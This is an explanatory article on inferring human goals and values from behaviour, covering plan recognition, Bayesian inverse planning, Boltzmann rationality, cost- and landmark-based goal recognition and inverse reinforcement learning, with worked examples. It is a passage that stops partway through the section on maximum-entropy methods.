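# Inferring human goals from observed behaviour: plan recognition, inverse reinforcement learning and value learning

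## What does it mean to infer a person's goals from their behaviour?

Goal inference is the task of working out what someone is trying to achieve from what they do. People do this constantly and mostly without effort, and AI researchers have tried since the 1970s to get machines to do it too. Two lines of work address the task. Plan recognition uses a short and often incomplete sequence of actions to infer the person's goal and their plan for reaching it. Inverse reinforcement learning uses a larger body of behaviour to infer a numerical score that represents what the person cares about. Both involve an *actor*, the person whose behaviour is the evidence, and an *observer*, the system that tries to infer what the actor wants.

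*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) begins with a woman walking down a street who pauses, turns and starts running the other way. She may be taking an erratic path to her original destination. She may have changed her mind about where to go. Or she may have finished an errand unknown to the onlooker, such as posting a letter, and be rushing to her next one. Her movements fit all three explanations, but an onlooker who wants to help has to choose one, because she could use directions if she is lost and needs no help if she has just posted a letter. Choosing requires knowledge from outside the scene, such as whether there is a mailbox nearby, how straight people usually walk and how often they change their minds.

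The observer also cannot assume that the result of an action was its goal. *Building machines that better understand human goals*, an article from MIT's computer science and AI laboratory (CSAIL), describes an experiment by the psychologists Warneken and Tomasello. An 18-month-old watches a man carry a stack of books to a closed cabinet, bang them against the door several times and make a puzzled noise. The toddler then walks over and opens the doors, having recognised the man's goal even though he had only hit the cabinet with the books.

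### Why learn from behaviour at all?

People are bad at writing down what they want, even though that would be simpler than having a machine infer it from their behaviour. In a stock example, a designer rewards a robot vacuum cleaner for each act of cleaning up dirt, so its best strategy is to keep dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. Driving is a more serious case. Any competent driver trades speed against safety and comfort, but *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that it may be difficult to specify exactly how to make those trade-offs. Showing someone how to drive is much easier.

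*Value learning* is the project of having an AI system learn what people value, so that nobody has to write it all out in advance. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who helped to found inverse reinforcement learning, describes the idea in the MIT CSAIL article: "the machine knows that it doesn't know what we want". Behaviour is an obvious source of evidence because people produce it all the time without being asked, but it doesn't reveal everything they value. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (De Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of someone who values having no scorpion in their bedroom but has never had the chance to show this by running away from one.

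The word "want" in that example can mean at least three things. Suppose the woman in the street did post a letter. Her *goal*, the state of the world she was trying to bring about, was to have the letter in the box, and she no longer had that goal once it was there. She may also have a lasting preference for letters over email, which will still influence what she does next month. She may have that preference because of something she values, perhaps an old friendship that she keeps up by post. Baker and colleagues draw part of this distinction when they separate general preferences, which apply across situations, from goals, which arise in a particular one.

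Writers on value learning disagree about whether values differ from preferences. De Font-Reaulx defines a value as an outcome paired with a number that represents how the person would judge that outcome on encountering it, and lets readers substitute "desire" or "preference" for "value". In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that people construct preferences from their values and reasons, so a ranking of options leaves out the thinking behind it. The separate words are worth keeping, if only because goals, preferences and values require different amounts of evidence. A few steps towards a mailbox can reveal a woman's goal, but establishing a preference takes repeated choices, and an observer might never discover that she values a friendship without working out why she writes letters.

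### The vocabulary of decisions

Both research traditions commonly describe the actor's situation as a *Markov decision process*, a model of someone making a sequence of choices. A *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment, and an *action* is something the actor can do in that state. In golf, one of Baker and colleagues' illustrations, the state includes the hole, the score, the stroke number and the position of the ball, while an action is a choice of club and shot. A transition model gives the probability of each next state, since a difficult shot may land in different places. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action.

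A *cost* is what an action takes out of the actor: in golf, 1 per shot. A *reward function* is more general. It gives a numerical score to states or actions, and so represents what the actor wants and how much; a cost is a negative reward. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky (2026), in *GRAIL*, state the usual aim of a policy, which is to make the expected value of this sum as large as possible:

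R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

Here R is the reward for taking action a in state s, and γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, makes later rewards count for less. Rewards can also represent goals. In Baker and colleagues' maze experiments, every move carries a penalty until the actor reaches the goal. A *plan* is the sequence or hierarchy of actions the actor intends to use to reach a goal.

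### Bayes' rule and Boltzmann rationality

Planning runs from a goal to actions. *Inverse planning* runs the other way: the observer takes a model of how people plan and uses Bayes' rule to recover the mental state that would have produced the actions. For goals the rule is

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The observer wants to know the left-hand side, which is how probable a goal is given what the actor did. P(goal), the prior, is how probable the goal was before the actor did anything. P(actions | goal), the likelihood, is how probable those actions would be if the actor had that goal. ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer multiplies the prior by the likelihood for each of the *candidate goals*, the goals it considers possible before looking at the evidence, then scales the results so they add up to 1.

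The likelihood is where the psychology comes in. An observer that expected perfect efficiency would give probability zero to any wasted step, and one stumble would then eliminate the actor's true goal for good. The usual remedy is *Boltzmann rationality*, the assumption that better actions are exponentially more likely than worse ones. With costs in place of rewards it reads

P(action | goal) = exp(−β × C(action)) / Σ exp(−β × C(a))

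C is the cost of an action plus the lowest cost of reaching the goal afterwards, and the sum Σ runs over every action a open to the actor. The parameter β controls how strongly these costs influence the actor's choice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain that the choice is completely random at β = 0, and that as β grows towards infinity the actor always takes the best action.

A small example shows the arithmetic. A corridor has seven cells in a row, with a goal at each end. The actor stands in the middle cell and can step left or right, each step costs 1, and β is 1. Suppose the actor wants the right-hand goal. A step to the right costs 1 and leaves two more to go, for a total of 3. A step to the left costs 1 and leaves four to go, for a total of 5. The probability of stepping right is therefore

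e⁻³ / (e⁻³ + e⁻⁵) = 1 / (1 + e⁻²) ≈ 0.88

If the actor wants the left-hand goal, the same calculation with left and right swapped gives a step to the right a probability of about 0.12. If the observer considered both goals equally probable beforehand, seeing a step to the right raises the probability of the right-hand goal to 88%. A second step to the right has the same two probabilities, because the better move still has an advantage of 2. Each such step multiplies the odds in favour of the right-hand goal by e², or about 7.4, so after two steps they are about 55 to 1, a probability of 98%.

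That is a lot of confidence from two steps, and it depends on every assumption in the set-up. If this actor chooses the right-hand end only one time in five, the same two steps give about 93%. If β is 0.5, so that the actor makes more mistakes, they give 88%. If the actor takes two steps right and then two steps left, the odds return to even, because a calculation with one fixed goal can only treat the turn as noise. The woman in the street would need a model in which goals can change. If the actor wants something in the sixth cell, the observer still reports 98% for the right-hand end, because the sixth cell was never among the candidate goals.

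The calculation also assumes that the actor knows where things are. De Font-Reaulx imagines a shopper, Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from the shelf. Ben may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and mistakenly believe that the can contains it. If the observer already knows that Ben hates anchovies, the second explanation is better.

The observer can also use its probabilities for the goals to predict the next action. It works out how likely each action is under each goal, then averages across the goals, weighting each by its current probability. After two steps to the right in the corridor, the chance of a third is about 87%.

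Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, trace the Boltzmann formula to the choice axiom of the psychologist Duncan Luce, under which the probability of picking an option is its desirability divided by the total desirability of all the options. The Boltzmann formula follows if desirability is an exponential function of reward. Luce had distinct options in mind, but roboticists often apply the formula to whole paths through space, many of which are nearly identical.

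This makes the Boltzmann model misjudge choices when some of the options are similar. If there are two equally good routes around an obstacle, one to the left and one to the right, the model gives each a probability of 0.5. Adding two slight variants of the right-hand route cuts the left-hand one to 0.25, although nothing about it has changed. Bobu and colleagues tested this on people recruited online. With one good route on each side, 47.5% went left. In a second group, which had three similar routes on the right, the Boltzmann model predicted that 23% would go left, and 41% did. The researchers' own model, which gives less weight to routes that resemble one another, predicted 47.5%. The second group had only 37 people, which is enough to show that the Boltzmann model was well off but too few to show that the new model is exactly right.

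Boltzmann rationality is still used despite such results, probably because it is simple and has one adjustable number, β. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still presents it as the standard model of human choice in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers infer a reward function from people's choices between pairs of a language model's outputs. With two options, the formula depends only on the difference in reward between them, just as each step in the corridor depended on a difference of 2. With β alone, it cannot represent a person who errs in the same direction every time.

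### Two research traditions

Plan recognition began as psychology as much as engineering. *The plan recognition problem* (Schmidt, Sridharan and Goodson, 1978) presented a system called BELIEVER as a theory of how people understand others' actions. *Retroactive Recognition of Interleaved Plans for Natural Language Dialogue* (Blaylock, 2001) describes the experiments behind it, in which people read about a series of actions and stopped at intervals to summarise what the actor was trying to do. Even when the evidence was very ambiguous, they offered a single hypothesis, kept it vague if they had to ("John is getting something to eat"), and replaced it when a later action ruled it out. Blaylock notes that most programs since then have instead started with many hypotheses and eliminated some as they went. The Bayesian calculation in the corridor example also considers many hypotheses, but it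 keeps them all and changes only their weights.

Henry Kautz and James Allen formalised plan recognition in logic in 1986. *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation* (Kautz, 1991), a fuller version, describes plan recognition as the inverse problem of planning. It gives an example in which the possible plans are hiking, hunting, robbing a bank and cashing a cheque. Someone gets a gun. If the observer's list of plans is complete, that person is either hunting or robbing a bank, but logic alone cannot determine which. Then the same person goes to a bank. They could be planning to hunt and to cash a cheque, but Kautz's theory selects the fewest plans that explain the observations, so it concludes that this is a robbery. Most people would hesitate to conclude this, because robberies are much rarer than errands. Kautz acknowledges that a major strength of the probabilistic approach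 is that it can treat some plans as more likely than others from the start, which it does through the prior in Bayes' rule. Later recognisers also did without the complete list of plans, by using planning software to work out how an actor might reach each goal.

Much of this later work concerns *goal recognition*, in which the observer has a fixed set of candidate goals and must identify which one the actor is pursuing. In full plan recognition, the observer must also identify the plan. *A Survey on Goal Recognition as Planning* (Meneguzzi and Pereira, 2021) describes goal recognition as an offshoot of plan recognition that has become a major subject of its own.

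*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a program has a reward function and learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, posed the problem of finding the reward function for which a given behaviour is optimal, and Ng and Russell (2000) developed algorithms for it in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted to teach machines skills by demonstration and to find out what a natural system, such as an animal, is optimising. Two of their three algorithms require the actor's entire policy, while the third needs only a finite set of observed trajectories. In every case, many different reward functions fit the same behaviour. The method in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* may never recover the expert's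 reward function, which is tolerable if the aim is only a car that drives well, but a serious problem if the aim is to learn what the driver values.

### Keyhole and intended recognition

Inferring goals also depends on whether the actor cares about the observer. In *keyhole recognition* the actor does not know about the observer or does not mind being watched, as if the observer were looking through a keyhole. In *intended recognition* the actor wants the observer to understand and acts accordingly. Kautz credits both terms to Cohen, Perrault and Allen. Their *Beyond question answering* (1982) starts from the observation that people expect a question-answering system to respond to their unstated goals and plans.

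WIZARD, a help program of the early 1980s that Blaylock describes, did keyhole recognition. It monitored the commands people typed, and when someone copied a file and then deleted the original, it suggested the rename command. The user had not been trying to tell WIZARD anything. Intended recognition occurs mainly in conversation, where a speaker relies on the listener to work out what they want. Blaylock's example is the question "Do you have a watch?", put to a robot. If the speaker has just glanced at a bare wrist, they want the time. If they are arguing with a friend about what sort of watches robots wear, they want to know the make. If they are trapped with the robot in a burning room and are building an escape device out of duct tape and a pencil, the right answer is "Yes".

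The corridor example is a keyhole case because the actor chooses steps only by how much effort they take. Someone who wanted to be understood might point, or set off with exaggerated purpose, and an observer that scored these actions only by effort could mistake a helpful signal for wasted effort. Other actors want to be misunderstood. Military planners have used plan recognition to infer an enemy's intentions from the movements of individual ships and aircraft, and an enemy has good reason to make those movements misleading. Blaylock found very little research on such actors.

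## How does plan recognition work out a goal from a few actions?

The corridor calculation was easy because anyone can count the steps to each end. In a kitchen or an airport, an observer needs some other way to work out what a person with a given goal would do. For a long time, researchers wrote out the possible plans in advance. Since 2009, many have used planning software to generate plans as needed, and some newer methods avoid most of this planning.

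### Plan libraries

A *plan library* is a stored set of recipes for reaching goals. *Sequential Plan Recognition* (2017) describes a library of basic actions, which the observer can see; complex actions, which consist of smaller ones; and rules for breaking each complex action down. The rules can set the order of steps. In the library of *Session Analysis using Plan Recognition* (2017), for example, a user has to log in before adding a card, but steps without such a constraint can come in any order.

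A plan recogniser works back from actions to goals, much as a parser works back from words to phrases and the structure of a whole sentence. Suppose a library contains recipes for tea, coffee and pasta, and the observer sees someone boil water, which fits all three. If the person then takes out a teapot, only tea still fits, and the observer can predict the remaining steps. If the person also fetches a broom, no single recipe covers every action, so the observer needs two plans, one for making tea and one for sweeping the floor. *Sequential Plan Recognition* allows for this by defining an explanation as a set of plans that together account for every observed action, with each action belonging to only one plan.

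Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains*, give the difficulty of collecting plans and coding them by hand as a reason to do without a plan library, particularly in a place like a city, where there are potentially infinite routes between two points. Even a large library may lack the plan a person is following, and then matching no longer works, as *Discovering Underlying Plans Based on Shallow Models* (2018) points out. For example, an observer whose only tea recipe starts with a kettle will not recognise that someone heating a mug of water in the microwave might be making tea.

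Libraries still suit areas where people know the possible plans in advance. *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (2025) gives video games and robotics as examples.

### Using a planner instead

A *planner* is software that takes a description of the situation, a goal and a list of possible actions, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. The list states what must be true before each action and what becomes true or false afterwards. Pouring tea, for instance, requires a full teapot and results in a full cup. In *Plan Recognition as Planning*, Ramírez and Geffner (2009) used a planner to find how an actor might reach each candidate goal. Somebody still has to write down the actions and candidate goals, but a short list of actions can cover a huge number of plans, including ones nobody thought of.

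Under their strict test, a goal remains a candidate only if at least one optimal plan for it, meaning a plan with the lowest possible cost, contains all the observed actions in the order they happened. The plan can have other actions in between, so the observer doesn't need to see every action. For example, the plan a, b, c, d, e, a contains the observations b, d, a, but not b, d, c, because its only c comes before d.

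In one of their examples, an actor starts in room A and could be going to room C, I or K. The observer sees the actor move from A to B and later from F to G. At least one shortest route to I includes both moves, as does at least one to K. No shortest route to C includes both, so the method rules out C, but it can't choose between I and K.

An ordinary planner cannot take observations into account, so Ramírez and Geffner turned the observations into extra goals. They gave each observed action a marker, a fact that becomes true only when the actor takes that action after all the earlier observed ones. For each candidate goal, the planner compares the lowest cost of reaching the goal alone with the lowest cost of reaching it with all the markers true. If the two costs are the same, the goal remains a candidate. In their example, an actor has six lettered blocks and is stacking them to spell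 "year", "yeast" or "tray". The shortest plan for each word takes 14 actions. When the plan must include the observed moves, "tray" still takes 14 and the other words take more, so the actor must be spelling "tray".

A planner also handles combined goals better than a plan library does. A person who needs milk and stamps will probably make one trip for both, but a library may list a separate trip for each. *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2010) explains that it isn't clear in general when two separate plans combine into a plan for both goals, whereas a planner can search directly for a plan that achieves both. Researchers who already have a library can still use it with a planner. *Heuristics for Planning, Plan Recognition and Parsing* (2016) shows how to convert a library into a planning problem, with zero penalty for every action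 so that no recipe is disadvantaged by the actions it uses.

The trouble with the 2009 test is that it assumes a perfectly efficient actor, so it has no tolerance for stumbles.

### Scoring goals by cost

The 2010 paper fixed this by giving every goal a probability. Its main example, Noisy Walk, uses an 11 by 11 grid. An actor starts in the middle of the bottom row and could be heading for any of six goals, A to F. A horizontal or vertical move has length 1 and a diagonal move has length √2, or about 1.41. The actor reaches E by a roundabout route. No shortest path to any goal contains the whole walk, so the 2009 test would reject all six, including E.

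Ramírez and Geffner compare two costs for each goal. One is the cost of the cheapest plan that reaches the goal and complies with the observations, meaning that it contains the observed actions in order. The other is the cost of the cheapest plan that reaches the goal without complying. If O stands for the observed actions and G for the goal, the cost difference is

Δ = cost(G, O) − cost(G, not O)

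and the likelihood of the observations comes from

P(O | G) / P(not O | G) = exp(−β × Δ)

This is Boltzmann rationality again, applied to a choice between two whole plans. The left-hand side is the odds that someone with goal G would do what the actor did, and β, as before, sets how strictly the actor avoids unnecessary cost. Because complying and not complying are the only possibilities, the two probabilities add up to 1, which gives

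P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(β × Δ))

The observer puts this into Bayes' rule with the prior for each goal.

After six steps of Noisy Walk, the cheapest way to reach A that includes the walk so far costs 7 + 3√2, or about 11.24. The cheapest way that doesn't include it costs 1 + 5√2, or about 8.07. The difference is about 3.17, which is a lot of wasted effort for someone going to A. For C, the difference is only 2(√2 − 1), or about 0.83. With β = 1, the calculation is:

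| Goal | Cost difference Δ | exp(−Δ) | P(O given G) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.17 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| C | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.30 |

If A and C were equally probable beforehand, C is now between seven and eight times as probable as A. Both likelihoods are below a half because the walk is inefficient for both goals, but the relative probabilities of A and C depend only on the ratio of their likelihoods. The leading goals are A, B and C until step 3, then C and D after step 7, and finally E, the true goal, alone after step 11. An observer who had to choose after seven steps would therefore have picked the wrong goal.

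The exact probabilities are less reliable than the ranking. If β is 0.1 instead of 1, the likelihoods for A and C become 0.42 and 0.48, which are hard to tell apart. Masters and Sardina found the same sensitivity when they tested the formula on large maps. Setting β to 1 tended to give probabilities of 0 or 1, and setting it to 0.01 made all the goals about equally probable, so they settled on 0.1. Changing β can reorder the goals only when their priors are unequal, because β determines how much evidence it takes to overcome a prior.

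Ramírez and Geffner use an example to justify comparing against the optimal plan that does *not* comply with the observed actions, rather than the optimal plan overall. An actor can move only horizontally and vertically, and its first move is upwards. There are three goals, L, M and R, all above the actor, with M directly above. The move fits a shortest path to all three, so comparing against the optimal plan overall would not separate them. But someone going to L or R could just as well have started sideways, while someone going to M had to go up. The move is therefore more likely if the goal is M, and observing it should raise M's probability.

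Masters and Sardina, in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition for Path-Planning* (2017), give costs for a version of this example in which the actor has taken several steps straight up. Reaching M costs 10 with those steps and 12 without them, so Δ is −2. Reaching L or R costs 15 either way, so Δ is 0. With β = 1, the likelihood is 0.88 for M and 0.5 for each of the others. Comparing against the lowest-cost plan for each goal, with or without those steps, would have given a three-way tie.

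### Plans that the formula does not count

The 2010 formula only approximates P(O | G), because it compares the optimal plan that contains the observed actions with the optimal plan that doesn't, and ignores all others. A proper calculation would add up the probabilities of all the goal's plans that contain those actions. Ramírez and Geffner acknowledge that if a goal has four optimal plans and only one contains the observed actions, the formula gives those actions a probability of one in two, when it should be one in four.

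The error can be much larger than that. Masters and Sardina describe a grid with two shortest paths to one goal and 3,003 to another, and an actor standing on a shortest path to both. Someone with only two shortest paths to choose from is far more likely to pass through that spot than someone with 3,003, so the sighting should strongly favour the first goal, but the formula gives both goals the same probability.

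Ramírez and Geffner consider the approximation reasonable when low-cost plans are much more likely than high-cost ones and no plans tie for the lowest cost, but grids have many ties. Adding up every path wouldn't necessarily be right for people either. Bobu and colleagues' experiment with routes around an obstacle suggests that people do not treat nearly identical routes as separate options, and most of those 3,003 paths differ from one another by only a turn or two.

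The method also assumes that actions always have the expected result and that actor and observer both know the initial state completely, so it doesn't cover someone looking for a lost object. It does work when some of the actions were not observed. Baker and colleagues' inverse planning is based on a similar idea, but Ramírez and Geffner point out that it requires an unbroken record of actions from the start and a stored value for every action in every state under every goal.

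### How long the planning took

Each candidate goal requires two runs of the planner, one for each cost. In the hardest of the six domains in the 2010 tests, the actor stacked six lettered blocks to spell one of 20 words, so each recognition problem required solving 40 planning problems. With an optimal planner, this took about 20 minutes when the observer saw a tenth of the actions and 35 minutes when it saw all of them. The true word was always among the top-scoring ones, but when the observer saw only a tenth of the actions, an average of six words tied for first place.

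Ramírez and Geffner also tried LAMA, a faster planner that doesn't guarantee a lowest-cost plan. When LAMA stopped at the first plan it found, a problem took about 53 seconds, but accuracy fell sharply. The true word was never among the top-scoring ones when a tenth of the actions were observed, and was among them only 73% of the time when all the actions were observed. The score is the difference between two plans' costs, so one poor plan can distort it badly. When LAMA had up to four minutes to improve its plans, the true word was among the top-scoring ones 75% of the time with a tenth of the actions and 100% of the time with three tenths or more.

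Other domains were much easier. In a kitchen with three possible goals (breakfast, lunch and dinner), the quick version of LAMA took less than two seconds and was right as often as the optimal planner. Both were right 88% of the time with a tenth of the actions and 100% of the time with half of them. These times are for the planners and computers of 2010, but the number of planner runs still grows with the number of goals, and an observer following a live actor has to repeat the runs after every new action.

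### When the question is where someone is going

Most of that work turns out to be unnecessary if the goals are destinations. Masters and Sardina imagine an airport security system trying to work out whether a passenger is heading for a particular gate. The obvious approach is to track the passenger through the terminal, including trips to the newsagent and the toilets, and to recalculate the probabilities at every step. They proved that the observer can usually get the same ranking of gates from just two locations, where the passenger came in and where the passenger is now:

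Δ = cost(current location to goal) − cost(start to goal)

The proof has two steps. First, if the actor has taken an inefficient route to a goal, the most efficient route doesn't match the observations. The best route that doesn't match them is therefore also the best route overall, which any route planner can find. The same holds if the actor's route is efficient but other routes are equally good. Second, the effort of reaching the current location is the same for every goal, so it cancels out when the observer compares goals.

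In the corridor, an actor who has taken two steps to the right is 1 step from the right-hand goal, down from 3, a difference of −2. The left-hand goal is now 5 steps away, up from 3, a difference of +2. The right-hand goal still ranks first. The short formula can change the ranking only in situations like the one with L, M and R, where the observed steps fit a shortest path to several goals and lie on every shortest path to at least one of them. It gives those goals the same score. The probabilities usually do change, so the formula is safe for ranking goals but not for estimating how likely each one is.

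Masters and Sardina tested this on maps made for video games and route-finding software. On maps of connected rooms, the 2010 formula averaged about a minute in the easiest conditions and often ran past their three-minute limit. The short formula took about three seconds. It also doesn't depend on the actor's history, so a security team could calculate the rankings for every spot in the building before anyone arrives.

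They also derived a distance within which a given goal is certain to be the most probable one, assuming equal priors. For two goals, it is

r = (c + a − b) / 2

where c is the distance between the goals, a is the distance from the start to the goal of interest, and b is the distance from the start to the other goal. If two gates are 9 units apart and lie 8 and 11 units from the entrance, the nearer gate is the most probable for anyone within 3 units of it, and the farther gate for anyone within 6. With more than two goals, the observer takes the smallest such distance.

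The result is convenient, but it means that scoring goals by cost ignores the route someone took to their current position. A passenger who walks straight to a gate gets the same ranking of goals as one who reaches the same spot after zigzagging between six other gates. Masters and Sardina concede that one could argue for giving the gate a higher probability for the direct walker, and most people watching would surely do so. The shortcut also relies on location being the only thing that matters, which isn't true in a kitchen, where a person's position reveals little about what they have already put in the bowl.

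### Landmarks

For tasks like cooking or stacking blocks, another shortcut is to check observations against a list of landmarks instead of running a planner. A *landmark* for a goal is a fact or an action that every plan for that goal must include. *Planning Landmark Based Goal Recognition Revisited* (Wilken, Cohausz and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a smart home divided into cells. A resident in cell k2 who wants to get to cell ba3 has to pass through h3 and ba1, so being in each of those two cells is a landmark. If a sensor detects the resident in h3, that is evidence for ba3 and for any other goal that has h3 as a landmark.

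Pereira and Meneguzzi (2016), in *Landmark-Based Plan Recognition*, used landmarks to filter out unlikely goals, and Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi (2019), in *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning*, developed several ways to score the goals that remain. In its simplest form, the score is

score(G) = landmarks of G achieved so far / all landmarks of G

and the observer picks the goal with the highest score, or several goals if they tie.

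A program can find the landmarks once, before the actor does anything. To check whether a fact is a landmark, it removes every action that could make the fact true and tests whether the goal is still reachable. Finding every landmark is as hard as planning, so the program runs this test on a simplified problem in which actions never undo anything. This is quick but may miss some landmarks. The order of landmarks also helps fill gaps in the observations. If every plan for a goal passes through A, B, C and D in that order and the actor is seen only at C, the program can count A and B as reached too.

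Pereira and colleagues give an example in which an actor is stacking blocks to spell RED, BED or SAD. The observer sees the actor make only two moves, lifting E off A and putting it on D. At that point, 6 of the 10 landmarks for RED have been achieved, compared with 5 of 10 for BED and 5 of 11 for SAD, which gives scores of 60%, 50% and 45%. The method therefore picks RED, which is the word the actor is spelling.

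RED doesn't come out ahead for a good reason, though. RED and BED both need E on top of D, and the two moves contribute the same three landmarks to each word. RED leads because block R was already clear and on the table before the actor touched anything. Wilken and colleagues object to counting landmarks that are true at the start. A goal with two such landmarks and two still to achieve begins with a score of 50%, while a goal with two such landmarks and eight still to achieve begins with 20%. The observer would therefore prefer the first goal before the actor had moved. When they left out these initial landmarks, recognition improved.

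A goal often has several parts, such as each block's position in a tower. Pereira and colleagues score a goal by calculating the share of landmarks achieved for each part and then averaging those shares. Wilken and colleagues show that this average can differ widely from the share of all landmarks achieved. If four parts have one landmark each, all achieved, and a fifth part has 30, none achieved, the average is 80%, but only 4 of the 34 landmarks, or 12%, have been achieved. Wilken and colleagues consider it an open question which score works better. Another version gives more weight to landmarks that few goals share, which seems sensible because a step that every goal requires doesn't help tell the goals apart.

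Landmarks made recognition much faster. In tests on 15 domains, Pereira and colleagues found that their scoring methods never took more than a second, while the 2009 method took up to 25 seconds and the 2010 method up to about 1,200. Under the main scoring method, a landmark stays counted once the actor achieves it, and detours don't lower a goal's score. This helps when the actor is clumsy, but it ignores how far someone has gone out of their way, which is the evidence Noisy Walk relied on.

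### Accuracy in 2026

In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) ran the landmark method as a baseline for language models in four domains: stacking blocks, working out what a student is doing on a campus, delivering packages by truck, and moving containers around a dock. They used 429 problems at each level of partial observation and 163 with every action visible, with about 14 candidate goals on average. The method took two to five seconds per problem.

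| Share of actions seen | True goal among those picked | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.8% | 39.4% |
| 30% | 59.4% | 54.2% |
| 50% | 69.0% | 63.7% |
| 70% | 87.4% | 82.1% |
| 100% | 98.8% | 89.1% |

Precision gives only partial credit for ties. If the method picks two goals and one is right, it scores a half. The two columns are fairly close because the method picked between 1.1 and 1.3 goals on average.

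The table's results for a tenth of the actions are more impressive than they look. In the block-stacking domain, that was fewer than two moves on average, yet the method found the right tower out of about 20 in 44% of cases. The dock was harder, at 38%, even though the observer saw nearly six actions. The campus reached 87% from a single action, but the observer had only two goals to choose from.

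Gusmão and colleagues used a benchmark whose designers had deleted actions at random, so the remaining actions could come from anywhere in the plan, including the end. An observer who saw only the first tenth of a plan would probably do worse, because people with different goals often start by doing the same things. When every action is visible, the actor has already reached the goal, so the 98.8% is mainly a check that the method works. The middle rows are the relevant ones for an observer who wants to help before the job is done, and with half the actions the method still misses the true goal in nearly a third of cases.

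The benchmark also makes the observer's task easier in two ways. The true goal is always on the list, and the behaviour comes largely from planning software, whose plans may be longer than necessary but all lead to the goal. A person making dinner, by contrast, may open the wrong cupboard, put the kettle on out of habit and then decide to order a pizza. Recognisers that learn from recorded behaviour, such as GRAIL, don't need to assume that actors plan the way the software does.

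## How does inverse reinforcement learning differ from goal recognition?

Cost-based goal recognition takes the actor's costs as given, such as a cost of 1 per step, and infers where the actor is going. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the costs themselves, by searching for a reward function that would make the actor's behaviour sensible. The first IRL algorithms assumed that the behaviour was optimal, while later ones allow for mistakes.

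### Constraints and margins

Ng and Russell began with the case where the observer knows the actor's whole policy. Suppose rewards depend only on the state, and write V(s) for the value of state s, meaning the discounted total reward the actor can expect from there. The policy is optimal if its action in every state leads to next states that are at least as valuable, on average, as those any other action leads to:

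Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) × V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)  for every state s and action a

Here π(s) is the action the policy picks, and the sums run over the possible next states s′. The conditions omit the reward for the present state because the actor gets it whichever action comes next, as Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show. V is a sum of the unknown rewards with known weights, so the conditions are linear inequalities, which standard software can solve.

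In the corridor of seven cells, suppose an actor steps right from every cell and stays in cell 7 on reaching it. The conditions require each cell's right-hand neighbour to be worth at least as much as its left-hand one. A reward of 1 for every turn spent in cell 7 satisfies them. A reward of zero everywhere also satisfies them, as Martin notes in *Lecture6 IRL*, because the actor then has no reason to prefer any other policy.

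To avoid such empty answers, Ng and Russell choose the reward function that makes the gap between the best and second-best actions as large as possible. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 per turn in cell 7, cell 5 is worth 8.1 and cell 3 about 6.6, so stepping right from the middle cell is better than stepping left by about 1.5. If every reward is zero, the gap is 0. The rewards need an upper limit because doubling them all would double every gap.

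Traffic on a motorway never repeats the same pattern, so a separate reward for every state doesn't help there. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead assume that the reward is a weighted sum of *features*, which are measurable properties of a situation, such as speed or the distance to the next car. The total reward for a drive is then the same weighted sum of the drive's feature totals, so a program that matches the expert's average totals gets the same average reward as the expert, whatever the weights are.

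Margin methods work poorly when behaviour is imperfect. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, relay an objection from Brian Ziebart and colleagues that these methods require the demonstration to beat every alternative by a fixed amount. But real demonstrations contain mistakes, and the features usually leave out something the expert cared about.

### A probability for every reward function

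Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, gives each possible reward function a probability instead of picking one. Write Q(s, a) for the value of an action: the reward for taking it plus the expected discounted reward from acting optimally afterwards. Q depends on the reward function R, and the rule is

P(R | behaviour) ∝ P(R) × Π [ exp(β × Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β × Q(s, b)) ]

The product Π runs over every observed state and action, and the sum Σ over every action b available to the actor in that state. Each factor is the Boltzmann probability of one observed choice. The product would also include the probability of the environment's observed responses, but Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, omit it because it doesn't depend on R.

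There are infinitely many reward functions, so the program can't score them all. Instead, it takes a random walk among them. At each step it proposes a small change to the current reward function and recalculates Q, and it tends to keep changes that raise the probability. The reward functions it visits form a sample from the distribution. If they differ in how heavily they penalize hills, the observer knows that the evidence doesn't show how much the driver minds them.

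According to Rawat and Rust, Ramachandran and Amir showed that the margin method is a special case, which finds the single most probable reward function given a prior belief that most rewards are about zero.

### Maximum entropy

Ziebart and colleagues took another route to a similar formula. Many policies can reproduce the demonstrator's average feature totals, and *maximum-entropy IRL* picks the one whose choices are otherwise as random as possible. The idea is to assume nothing about the actor beyond what the data require. Where actions have certain results, each path then has a probability proportional to exp(total reward). The policy is again a softmax, the general name for the Boltzmann form, but it uses a different Q:

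Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × (expected V of the next state)

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a)

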